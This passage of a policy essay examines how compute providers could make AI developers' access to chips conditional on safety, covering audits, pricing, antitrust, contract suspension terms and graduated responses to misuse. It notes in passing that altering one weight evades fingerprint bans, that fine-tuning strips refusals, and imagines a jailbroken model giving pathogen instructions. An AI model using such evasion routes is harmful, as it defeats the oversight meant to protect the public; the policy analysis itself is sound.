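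Such a penalty could also make the audits worse. Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees who speak freely, and employees may say less if a remark could make their company lose 220,000 chips. The auditor might also report "not enough access to tell" rather than a finding that would shut down a popular service. Both problems would ease if smaller breaches carried smaller penalties, or if automatic sanctions were limited to plain facts, such as whether a required test took place, with the auditor's broader opinions about risk treated as advice.

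## What would fair terms and a fair price be?

A developer that accepts audits and penalties will also want to know what it must pay and whether its competitors face the same terms. "Fair" could mean that a provider serves every customer on equal terms, or that it favors customers that act safely.

### Equal terms or better terms for careful developers

A common carrier, such as a railroad, must treat customers equally by serving anyone who pays its usual price. Congress imposed rules of this kind on American railroads in 1887, partly because some had given secret rebates to big shippers such as Standard Oil, which could then undercut smaller oil companies. A few companies own most computing power, so a provider that gives one AI developer a better deal can similarly help decide which developer wins.

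The argument for favoring careful developers is that safety work takes time and money. If everyone pays the same for compute, a developer that skips safety tests has lower costs than one that runs them, and can spend the savings on making its models more capable.

Musk's offer mixes the two ideas. In a post that Willison reproduces, he compared it to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites, but limited it to AI companies that are taking the right steps. SpaceX has shown that it can do business with rivals by launching satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, whose internet services compete with its Starlink. But it doesn't assess whether OneWeb is good for humanity before selling it a launch, so these launches are no evidence that SpaceX would judge a rival's conduct fairly. SpaceX also can't take back a satellite once it is in orbit, whereas it keeps control of the chips it leases.

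In the launch business, the government sets the safety conditions. Federal agencies review commercial satellites and can block any that would endanger public safety or national security. Their rules also cover SpaceX's own satellites. Similarly, railroads generally have to carry even toxic chemicals such as chlorine, as long as the shipper follows federal safety rules.

These examples suggest that the two kinds of fairness can be combined. A provider could adopt a written safety standard, preferably someone else's, and charge the same price to everyone who meets it. Its own AI lab would have to meet the standard too. Musk's offer falls short because he has published no standard and his condition doesn't apply to Grok.

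Outsiders also can't tell whether SpaceX charges its customers equal prices. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google leases about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month, or roughly $8,400 per chip. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $3,800 per chip. Google may be getting newer, faster chips, so the gap doesn't prove that SpaceX treated it worse.

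A fair price is even less clear. Regulators usually let an electric utility charge its costs plus a limited profit. According to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Musk told an investment conference in November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion a year in revenue from a $35 billion investment. At that rate, revenue would equal the investment in under nine months, before subtracting power and other running costs. A utility regulator would be very unlikely to allow such prices, but customers agree to them when chips are scarce.

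### California's public price list

California legislators tried to require equal terms in early versions of SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required operators of large computing clusters to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule. It would also have prohibited "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in deciding prices or access. Developers that sold access to the largest models would have had the same duties.

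The pricing clause was unusual for a safety bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, as a co-sponsor alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group. That may explain why the clause was included.

The clause would probably have ruled out a safety discount. It let operators give free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial research, but not to careful companies. Making safety a condition of access might have been legal, though, because the price list was "subject to" terms of service. An operator could apparently have written a safety requirement into those terms and charged the same price to every customer that accepted them.

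The bill was vague about enforcement. The attorney general could sue, but the bill based its fines on the cost of developing a model, which makes little sense for a company that only rents out chips. Published prices also make it easier for sellers in a small market to keep prices high without agreeing to, because each can see what the others charge.

### Ways to put a price on safety

An entry condition gives a developer no reason to do more than the minimum. Other tools would change what the developer pays or how soon it gets its chips.

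Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute. They also cite a 2021 model by Han and colleagues in which a government taxes unsafe development or subsidizes safe development. Both measures reduced risk under some conditions, but only taxes could hold back useful innovation.

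| Tool | Who has proposed it, or something close | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One price with an entry condition | Heim and colleagues, using government licenses | No reward for exceeding the minimum |
| Safety discount | Jensen and colleagues, as a subject for research | Somebody has to pay for it |
| Surcharge for developers that make no commitment | Apparently nobody in detail | A rich developer can pay it and carry on |
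| Deposit that a developer forfeits after a breach | Apparently nobody in detail | A provider that keeps the money gains from finding a breach |
| Priority in the queue | The British government, for its AI Safety Institute | Worth little when chips are plentiful |
| Subsidized public compute | California, with CalCompute | Too little compute for the leading developers |
| Tax on unsafe development | Han and colleagues | The government has to measure safety |
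| Tradable permits for large training runs | Apparently nobody in detail | The highest bidder may not be the safest |

Some of these tools already exist for electricity. The law firm Pillsbury describes proposed California tariffs that would require data centers to make minimum payments, meet credit requirements, and possibly pay a termination charge if they leave early. The termination charge is close to a deposit, but it protects other electricity customers from paying for unused power lines. *SB 1168* (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026) describes a bill that would tax the electricity of data centers drawing 20 megawatts or more to help pay utilities' wildfire costs. Neither charge depends on what the data center's customers do with AI, but both show that legislators are willing to charge large computing sites for the costs they impose on others.

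With tradable permits, like those used for pollution, a government would decide how much large-scale training to allow each year, issue permits for that amount, and let developers buy and sell them. This suits pollution because a ton of sulfur dioxide does roughly similar damage whoever emits it. But two training runs of the same size can carry very different risks, so the permits would limit the amount of training without making developers more careful.

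### How a discount can make a race more dangerous

A discount for a careful developer also affects its competitors, and may make them less careful. Jensen and colleagues built a model of this. Each developer buys compute and divides it between making its system more capable (performance) and making it safer:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

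"Safety" means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance. A and B measure how good the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly more compute helps. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone.

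The effect of changing the price for every developer depends on θ. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, and that every developer doubles both kinds of compute because chips have become cheaper. If θ is 1.5, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 19%. In general, a higher price makes the race safer in the model only when θ is greater than α/β. This is a reason to tax compute if safety gets much harder as models improve, and a reason not to if it doesn't. Jensen and colleagues note that there was far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does.

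If one developer is much more worried about safety than its competitor, giving it alone a discount usually helps more than giving the competitor the same discount. But if it is only somewhat more worried, the discount often makes the race more dangerous. The competitor falls behind, cuts its safety spending to keep up, and may add more risk than the favored developer removes. A huge discount avoids this problem because the competitor can no longer compete and the winner can afford to spend heavily on safety, but it would give one company something like a monopoly.

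These results were computed for selected values, so they are not proven to hold in general. The model also assumes that the value of winning is fixed and that nobody enters or leaves the race. More importantly, the favored developer gets its discount however it behaves. A discount that it would lose if it stopped testing its models could work better, because it would have to spend on safety to keep the money. The model is therefore mainly a warning against giving a company cheap compute because it seems responsible. Musk came fairly close to doing that when he approved Anthropic after meeting its staff and being impressed, although there is no sign that he gave it a discount.

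### When it pays to comply

A simple formula shows how large a discount or penalty would have to be. A developer that cares only about money will keep a safety commitment if

c ≤ d + pL

where c is the monthly cost of keeping it, d is the monthly discount for doing so, p is the chance each month that the provider detects a breach and revokes the compute, and L is what the developer would lose from revocation.

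Suppose, for illustration, that the safety work costs $50 million a month, revocation would cost the developer $3 billion, and there is no discount. Then p has to be at least 50/3,000, or about 1.7% a month. At that rate, a developer that kept breaking its commitment would have about an 18% chance of losing its compute within a year. The required probability is fairly low because losing the compute would cost so much.

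Now suppose the developer pays $1.25 billion a month for compute, as Anthropic did under the June terms, and gets a 5% discount. The discount saves it $62.5 million a month, which is more than the safety work costs, so it pays to comply even if p is zero. With a 2% discount, worth $25 million a month, p has to be about 0.8% for compliance to pay.

The 5% discount works even if the provider can't detect breaches, but only if developers must prove that they complied to get it. If a developer only had to say that it was complying, it could take the $62.5 million and skip the work. A discount therefore suits commitments that a developer can prove it has kept, such as running a particular test. The discount would also cost the provider $750 million a year, and most of the benefit would go to the public, so the provider would probably want a government or an insurer to share the cost.

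The results depend heavily on c. Running tests might cost $50 million, but holding back a dangerous model could cost far more. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $3.3 billion a month. If a month's delay cost it a tenth of that, c would be about $330 million, and without a discount p would have to be 11%. So a developer may have the strongest reason to break the commitments that matter most in an emergency.

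L is also uncertain. A developer that could quickly rent chips elsewhere might lose only $500 million, and p would then have to be 10% to cover the original $50 million. The formula also assumes that the provider never punishes a careful developer by mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is q each month, the condition becomes c ≤ d + (p − q)L. With the original numbers and a q of 1%, p has to be about 2.7%. Unreliable monitoring would weaken the incentive even if it caught more real breaches.

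The formula also assumes that the provider would carry out the threat, and it leaves out a developer's other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits, its reputation, and the consciences of its staff. It doesn't account for whether the safety work is worth $50 million to the public, so a provider could use a large enough penalty to enforce a pointless rule.

A deposit would work similarly. If a developer put up $1 billion and lost it after a proven breach, a 5% monthly chance of detection would be enough to offset the $50 million. That is three times the chance that revocation requires, but taking a deposit would not shut down a service that people rely on. An independent third party should hold the money, and the provider should not receive it after a breach, because that would give the provider a financial incentive to find one.

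### Raising the price for a customer that can't leave

A large L gives the developer a reason to behave well, but it also exposes the developer to what economists call hold-up. Once one side depends on a deal, the other can demand better terms by threatening to end it.

On the *All-In* podcast in November 2026, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya described how SpaceX might do this. If compute became scarce, he said, SpaceX could use its 90-day exit to cancel Anthropic's lease, then offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He called this "the kingmaking move". He expected a shortage because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax breaks for data centers and slow their construction. In Texas, for example, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centers.

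Musk replied on X that either side can exit. If compute became plentiful and cheap, SpaceX would lose revenue, and he thought neither side should complain about how such a gamble turned out.

He is right that the contract lets both companies leave on the same terms, but leaving may be harder for Anthropic. It would have 90 days to replace its chips, while Musk estimates that SpaceX needs eight or nine months to get a data center running and that its competitors usually need two and a half years. SpaceX told regulators in June that it expects to find other customers easily.

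SpaceX also has a lot to lose. Cape Fear Advisors finds that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers together bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic is also arranging other supplies, including up to two gigawatts of capacity using AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. Palihapitiya's threat would therefore be strongest when exit first becomes possible, early in 2027, and would probably weaken as Anthropic's other chips arrive.

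A price rise is hold-up only to the extent that it exceeds what another customer would pay. Suppose that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, that another customer would pay $2 billion for the same chips, and that Anthropic would lose $4 billion a month without them. Raising the price to $2 billion would only match the other customer's offer. A price between $2 billion and $4 billion would take advantage of Anthropic's difficulty in leaving. Palihapitiya's forecast could involve either kind of increase, since a severe shortage would raise prices for everyone.

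Hold-up matters for safety because a provider could use a vague harm condition to accuse a developer of a breach, reclaim the chips, and offer them back at a higher price. The Next Web reported in May that Musk had promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but that phrase doesn't specify a price. A contract could remove much of the temptation by requiring the provider to offer the chips back at the old price once the developer had fixed the problem. It could also forbid the provider from using the chips for its own models until an arbitrator had ruled on the breach.

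### Competition law

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also have an interest in which developer succeeds, as SpaceX does. They build AI models themselves and have invested in the developers they supply. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, covers three such partnerships. According to the public figures it gives, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

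The partnerships gave the developers discounted compute, to varying degrees, and required them to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. So providers already give some developers better terms, but in return for shares and business rather than safe conduct. FTC staff worried that a provider might limit compute for its partner's competitors, and thought it could use confidential information about the partner's models and customers to improve its own products. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

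Safety conditions could make both problems worse. A provider could choose a standard that its own partner already meets, and it would learn more about its customers' work from the monitoring. But the staff did not claim that any of the companies had broken the law. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considered the study's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

Under American law, a provider acting alone can usually choose its customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. The main federal law against price discrimination covers goods, so it probably doesn't apply to cloud services. The EU is stricter with dominant companies and bars them from putting some customers at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse terms for the same service.

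Conditional provision works best when all the large providers impose the same terms, but providers that act together take a much bigger legal risk than those that act alone. An agreement among competitors not to supply somebody is a group boycott, which can be illegal even if its purpose sounds good.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, a 1961 US Supreme Court case, is a close parallel. Gas companies refused to supply gas for a heater that their trade association had not approved. The manufacturer sued, claiming that the association's safety tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers influenced them. The Court let the lawsuit go ahead. It has since been more open to private safety standards if they rest on expert judgment and companies with a stake in the result can't bias them. Compute providers would therefore be legally safer using an independent body's standard than one of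 their own, especially if each provider decided separately whether to adopt it.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 could show how far courts will let AI companies cooperate. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and the leaders of the other companies publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from competition law.

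The case concerns the pace of development, and nobody in it has refused to supply compute. But two of the defendants, Google and SpaceX's AI business, rent out chips. If a few public statements can amount to an illegal agreement, providers that announced similar safety conditions within days of each other would have reason to worry. The subscribers still have to show that the companies agreed to something rather than merely expressed the same opinion.

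Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work need not wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already tried to create an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

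An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked whether such cooperation already fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. New guidance may be coming, since the Justice Department and the FTC are revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. If the new guidance covered sharing test results but not joint refusals to supply, the most useful form of conditional provision would remain legally uncertain. A law requiring every provider to impose the same condition would largely avoid the problem, because providers would not need to agree on one among themselves.

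### Small developers

The same terms can be much harder on a small company, because a percentage discount saves it less money. Suppose an outside audit costs $300,000 a month. With a 5% discount, a developer that spends $1.25 billion a month on compute would save $62.5 million, about 200 times the cost of the audit. A developer that spends $2 million a month would save only $100,000, so it would lose money by complying. A provider could avoid this by paying a fixed amount toward each audit, or by applying the conditions only to large customers.

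Heim and colleagues would cover only the largest providers and customers, and for that reason expect their scheme to have little effect on competition.

Amendments to SB 1047 moved it in the same direction. The April 2024 version had no minimum cost. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As training methods improved, a fairly small company might have built such a model cheaply and had to follow the same rules as Google. A later version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million.

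Applying the rules only above a minimum training cost protects small developers, but it also exempts more models as compute gets cheaper. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 needs about 69 million hours to do 10^26 operations. Once an hour on an H100 costs less than about $1.44, a developer could train a model with that much compute for under $100 million and avoid the rules, although the model would be no safer than one that cost more to train.

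## What happens when compute is withdrawn from a running system?

If a developer breaks a condition after its models are in use, the provider can enforce it only by taking chips away from a service that people are using. Cloud companies often cut off customers who fail to pay or break the rules, and standard contracts already allow this. Cutting off a customer stops its machines quickly but is much less certain to stop the harm.

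### The steps of a cutoff

Suppose attackers break into a hospital's network with the help of an AI model, and the model's developer rents its chips from a cloud provider. The hospital reports this to the provider, which has to find out whether the report is true and whether the developer has broken its contract. Because the provider sees little of what its customers run, it will usually depend on evidence from the hospital, the police or the developer.

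If the provider decides to act, it sends the developer a notice that names the breach, lists the services that will stop and explains how to appeal. It then blocks new jobs before stopping the running ones. Large jobs usually run under software that restarts anything that fails, so if the provider stopped a job first, that software might start it again on other machines within minutes.

Stopping a training run does fairly little damage. The software saves its progress at intervals, so the developer loses only the work since the last save and can continue later on other chips. When an inference service stops, requests in progress fail, and users see errors unless the developer can send their requests to another data center.

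Next, the provider revokes the passwords and digital keys that let the developer's staff and software control the machines. It can immediately remove the right to start machines but leave the right to read stored files in place for longer, so that the developer can collect its data.

The hardest part is deciding what to do with the developer's stored files, including the model weights. If the provider returns the weights, the developer gets back the model involved in the misuse. If the provider deletes the files, it may destroy evidence that investigators need, and perhaps the developer's only copy of some of its work. If the provider keeps them, a possible competitor holds the developer's most valuable property. A contract could require the provider to lock the files, without reading them, until an investigator or a court decides what should happen to them.

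### What cloud contracts allow

The customer agreement of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), lets it suspend all or part of a customer's service immediately on notice. It can do so if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach, or that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, could expose somebody to legal liability or could be fraudulent. The clause also covers use by the customer's own users, so it would probably cover the attack on the hospital even if the developer knew nothing about it.

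Ending the contract normally takes longer. AWS gives a customer 30 days to fix a material breach, but it can terminate immediately if the problem that led to a suspension can't be fixed, or to comply with a government's request. It can also end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice, compared with 90 days in SpaceX's lease to Anthropic.

Google's terms have become similar. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that in September 2026 Google Cloud gave itself the right to terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a breach can't be fixed. Customers previously had 30 days.

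| Step | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending service | Immediately on notice | Immediately on notice, in four kinds of case |
| Ending the contract after a breach | After 30 days to fix it, or immediately if the customer can't | After 30 days to fix it, or immediately if the customer can't |
| Keeping the customer's files | For 30 days after the contract ends, but with no such promise if AWS ends it for cause | Until a project has been suspended for nine months, when Google marks it for deletion |

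A Google Cloud "project" is a container for one set of machines and files. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google expects the owner to fix a violation immediately and may otherwise suspend the project. When it suspends a project, Google shuts down everything running in it and emails the owner with a way to appeal. Once Google has marked a project for deletion, it deletes most of the contents after about 30 days and some stored files much sooner. A developer that kept its only copy of a model there could lose it if it didn't appeal promptly.

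Developers that spend billions of dollars usually negotiate their own contracts, most of which are secret. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which is partly public, has an acceptable use policy attached. CoreWeave's standard *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) holds the customer responsible for violations by anyone who uses its account, even without permission. It also lets CoreWeave act against uses the policy doesn't specifically describe. Musk's harm condition is therefore less unusual than it sounds, since cloud companies already reserve broad powers to judge their customers' conduct.

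These terms give a provider little financial reason to avoid mistakes. A suspended AWS customer still owes any fees AWS bills for the suspension period, and neither side is liable to the other for lost profits or for the service being unavailable. If AWS wrongly shut down a developer for a week, AWS would lose some goodwill and perhaps a customer, while the developer could lose a week's revenue with little hope of compensation. A large developer would presumably try to negotiate better protection.

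### Cutting off an account or a single model

Providers enforce all these clauses at the account level, by cutting off all or part of a customer's account regardless of what it is running. This requires very little information, because the provider already knows which machines it has assigned to which customer. It also controls the machines' power, network connections and management software. Heim and colleagues rated account-level enforcement "highly feasible" in 2024 and noted that providers already used it widely.

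Model-level enforcement would stop one dangerous model while the customer's other work continued. Heim and colleagues judged this impossible unless the provider could see the customer's code or data. Without that access, two models of similar size running on the same kind of chip look much alike. The provider can stop a particular job, but it won't recognize the same model if the customer loads it into another job.

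Contracts can make model-level enforcement harder by limiting what the provider may look at. Two of CoreWeave's contracts, excerpted in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, give the company "no obligation (or right)" to examine customers' data for information subject to specific legal requirements. AWS's limits on viewing customers' content don't apply when a government body issues a binding order, so a court could make model-level enforcement possible there, but only after a delay.

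The task is much easier when the provider runs the model itself. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude and other companies' models through its Bedrock service, and could withdraw one model while leaving the others available. Heim and colleagues' analysis excluded such services and covered customers that rent machines and run their own software. Withdrawing Claude from Bedrock would not affect the copies that Anthropic runs on machines it rents from Amazon.

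Confidential computing might let a provider block particular models on rented machines. A chip could report a digital fingerprint of the weights it had loaded, and the provider could refuse to run any model whose fingerprint was on a banned list. But changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint, so a developer could evade the ban in seconds. A list of approved models would be harder to get around, because the chips would run nothing else. Heim and colleagues mention blocking unapproved models automatically. But developers make many experimental versions of a model and would probably object to registering each one. Without such a list, confidential computing makes the provider's job harder, because it hides the customer's work.

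More of the necessary technology exists now than in 2024. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting models in use, and finds that commercial products already use the technology behind 15 of them. But these controls work reliably only if the company offering the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None was adequate against a company with a government's resources behind it. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

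So model-level enforcement is now fairly practical when the developer cooperates, but a cooperative developer could withdraw the model on its own anyway. For an uncooperative developer, Heim and colleagues' judgment still seems broadly right.

A contract could require a developer to run each major model in its own Google Cloud project, or the equivalent elsewhere, so that the provider could stop one model without stopping the others. This might be an easy compromise, but the provider would still have to trust the developer not to move the model into another project.

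### Why a cutoff may not stop the harm

Suppose a developer rents equal amounts of compute from four suppliers, and a harmful use of its model needs 1% of the total. If one supplier discovers the harm and withdraws, the developer still has 75% of its compute, which is 75 times what the harmful use needs. If two more withdraw, it still has 25 times what is needed. A lack of compute is certain to stop the harmful use only if all four suppliers withdraw.

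Losing some compute might slow the harmful use a little. If the developer cut everyone's service by a quarter, an attack that needed three days of computing would take four. But the developer would be more likely to cut its research to protect its paying customers. The attackers may be among those customers and might not notice any difference.

Each provider's billing records cover only its own machines, as Ansari points out in his paper on hardware, so the remaining suppliers may not know that anything is wrong. A supplier that acts alone may therefore lose a large customer while the harm continues in a competitor's data center.

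Withdrawal works better against large training runs, because a cutoff does more to stop a harmful activity that uses a larger share of the developer's compute. If a forbidden run needed 80% of that compute, losing one supplier would force the developer to drop all its other work and still train more slowly. Such a run also usually needs its chips close together, so the supplier hosting it can stop it without other suppliers' help, at least until the developer finds another site.

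Anthropic's position is similar to the example, except that its commitments to its suppliers are unequal. Microsoft accounts for about 8% of the total Anthropic has committed to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. Even if Anthropic pays SpaceX the maximum of $120.5 billion, the other three will account for about 69% of the total. Kahn reports that Anthropic also has deals with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda, and that its cloud compute commitments total at least $475 billion.

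These figures cover spending over several years, so they are only a rough guide to how many chips each company supplies today. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's working chips could be larger than its share of the spending, because it delivered them so quickly. But Claude already runs on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's, so Anthropic could keep a small use going without Colossus.

### The right to switch providers

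The EU's Data Act, whose rules on switching cloud providers took effect in September 2025, also helps customers move. It was meant to stop providers from trapping their customers. As adopted, it lets a provider demand at most two months' notice from a departing customer. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, help with it, and keep the service running in the meantime. Afterwards the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge for the switch.

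CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* lets a customer leave at any time during the agreed term by giving two months' written notice, even if the developer has signed up for several years.

These rules protect a developer from a provider that uses the developer's weights and data to keep it from leaving. They would also limit the hold-up problem, since a developer facing an unfair price or a false accusation could move. But the right covers data and software, which a developer can move only if it finds spare chips elsewhere. The right applies to customers in the EU, so it would help a European developer such as Mistral more than an American one that signs its contracts in the United States.

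A developer that deserves a sanction can use the same rights. If it expects an auditor to report a serious breach in three months, it can give notice today and be running on another provider's chips by the time the report arrives, and its old provider would have to help it move. The Act doesn't appear to stop a provider from suspending a customer that has broken its contract, but suspension has little effect once the customer has left.

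It would be better to ensure that new providers learn of any finding of misuse against a developer than to make switching harder, which would also trap developers that had done nothing wrong. Providers could ask every large new customer whether an earlier provider had suspended it or was investigating it, much as insurers ask about past claims. A regulator could check the answers, which would reduce the antitrust risk of competitors sharing information about a customer.

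### Copies of the weights and harm already done

Even if all four suppliers withdrew together, the model might still be running elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection can carry that in under half an hour, so a developer with 30 days' notice has far more time than it needs to make copies. A thief who gets into the developer's storage before the cutoff also has time to copy the model. Deleting the provider's copy has no effect on the others.

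Openly released weights are even harder to control, because the original developer may have no say in how people use them. Withdrawing the developer's compute may delay its next model but doesn't affect the one already released. People who download a model can also train it further to remove its built-in refusals. Ansari finds that this defeats the safeguards inside the model, although controls outside it, such as a provider's power to close an account, can still work.

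A provider can still shut down a copy of a stolen or open model that runs on its own machines, and it may be the only company that can find out who is running that copy. *Deployment Corrections* compares such a shutdown to taking down the servers behind a website that sells illegal drugs when nobody knows who runs the site. The authorities would have to repeat the process for each copy, and some small models run on ordinary computers that no provider controls.

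A cutoff cannot recover patient records that the attackers have already copied from the hospital. It may protect the next hospital, and the fear of losing compute may make other developers more careful. Those are reasonable grounds for a cutoff, but a provider that relies on them should also ask whether a smaller step would protect the next hospital just as well.

### Who else is affected

The people who lose most from a cutoff may have had nothing to do with the breach. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Many of them have presumably built Claude into their products or daily work. If Claude stopped suddenly, a bank's customer service or a software company's coding tools could stop too.

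*Deployment Corrections* warns that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries, and says the problem will probably grow as more customers depend on AI models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many people relied on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have used for a year would be much harder.

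A cutoff would also disrupt the developer's safety work, because testing for dangerous abilities and scanning requests for misuse both need chips. Suppose a developer uses half its compute to serve customers and half for research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025. If it loses a quarter of its total compute but keeps the same amount for customers, its research compute falls by half. Safety work would also lose half its compute if its share of research stayed the same, and more if managers prioritized finishing the next model.

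The investigation may need compute. In one of the paper's imagined incidents, a company shuts down a model that has begun to behave strangely and then has to test it to find out why. A developer that had lost all its chips couldn't do that, so a provider could leave it a small number for safety tests and monitoring, with no outside users. A thousand chips would probably be enough for a lot of testing. The provider would have to make sure the developer didn't use them for something else, which is easier with a thousand chips than with a cluster the size of Colossus.

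Users who lose one service will also look for another. Anthropic's business customers can often leave with little or no notice, and they might choose a developer that takes less care. *Deployment Corrections* warns that a cautious company that withdraws its own model may lose customers to a careless one. Customers could move in the same way if a strict compute provider cuts off a developer while a lenient one supplies the developer's rivals.

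### Smaller steps

*Deployment Corrections* lists many ways to restrict a model without shutting it down, and recommends using mild measures readily and severe ones rarely. It was written for developers, which can act much more precisely than a compute provider. The main options, including some that only a provider would use, compare as follows:

| Response | Who can do it | What keeps running | Main weakness |
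|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the offending user | The developer | Service for everyone else | The user may open another account |
| Disable one feature | The developer | The rest of the model | It may break customers' software |
| Throttle (slow down) use | The developer, for each user; the provider, for a whole account | A slower service | It reduces the harm without ending it |
| Block new training | The developer or the provider | The current service | It does nothing about a model already in use |
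| Withdraw one model | The developer, or a provider that runs the model itself | The developer's other models | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Suspend the account | The provider | The developer's work with other suppliers | Innocent users and safety work lose out too |

The obvious first response to the attack on the hospital is to remove the user. AWS's contract already requires a customer to suspend any of its users immediately once it learns that they have caused a violation. The provider can pass on the hospital's report and let the developer find the account. This would work badly if the attackers were using dozens of accounts under false names, so the developer might also need to check the identities of its heavier users.

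Disabling a feature makes sense when the danger comes from one ability. A developer could stop a model from browsing the web or running other software, or filter out answers that look like the genome of a virus. But changing a feature can also disrupt legitimate customers. For example, if the developer reduces how much text the model can read at once, programs that send it long documents will stop working.

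Throttling can be precise when the developer does it. In another imagined incident in *Deployment Corrections*, a company raises its hourly limit on user requests. The higher limit makes automated agents practical, and some people use them to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, which hardly affects a person typing questions but severely slows an agent that makes thousands of requests. It exempts emergency services and other critical customers that it approved beforehand. A provider that throttled the developer's whole account would slow the emergency services along with the agents.

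A provider can block new training without the developer's help by refusing extra chips or stopping jobs that look like training. This is a good response to a developer that has skipped a promised safety test, because it delays the next model without interrupting service for current users. But it doesn't help the hospital, and it depends on telling training from inference. A provider that relied on the 2026 detectors alone would stop some legitimate jobs.

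Exemptions also carry risks. In a third scenario, people use a leaked model to get past the safeguards on a company's best model, which then gives out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. Some emergencies justify a full shutdown despite its drawbacks.

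Compute may also have to be withdrawn quickly. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software, and an AI system could fail as fast. Allowing 30 days to fix a breach would not help in such a case, so *Deployment Corrections* recommends automatic limits for some dangers, backed by staff who can order a shutdown without waiting for senior managers. It also suggests that developers, regulators and compute providers agree in advance on who does what, with a direct line between providers and the police.

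Such a plan could give the developer a short deadline, perhaps a few hours, to take the narrowest step that would work. The provider would act only if the developer refused, failed or was itself causing the harm, and could then suspend the account if necessary. As long as the developer cooperated, the decision would stay with the company that knows the most about the model.

The plan would also have to cover how the developer gets its compute back. *Deployment Corrections* recommends a very high bar for restoring a model that could cause a catastrophe, including extensive tests that ideally involve outside experts. This can take a long time. In the scenario with the automated agents, the company needs several months to identify the culprits and lift its limits. AWS's standard terms let it permanently close an account if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days of suspension, so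 a developer that was doing everything right could lose its account before it finished the repair.

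## Can compute be taken back from a developer that owns its chips?

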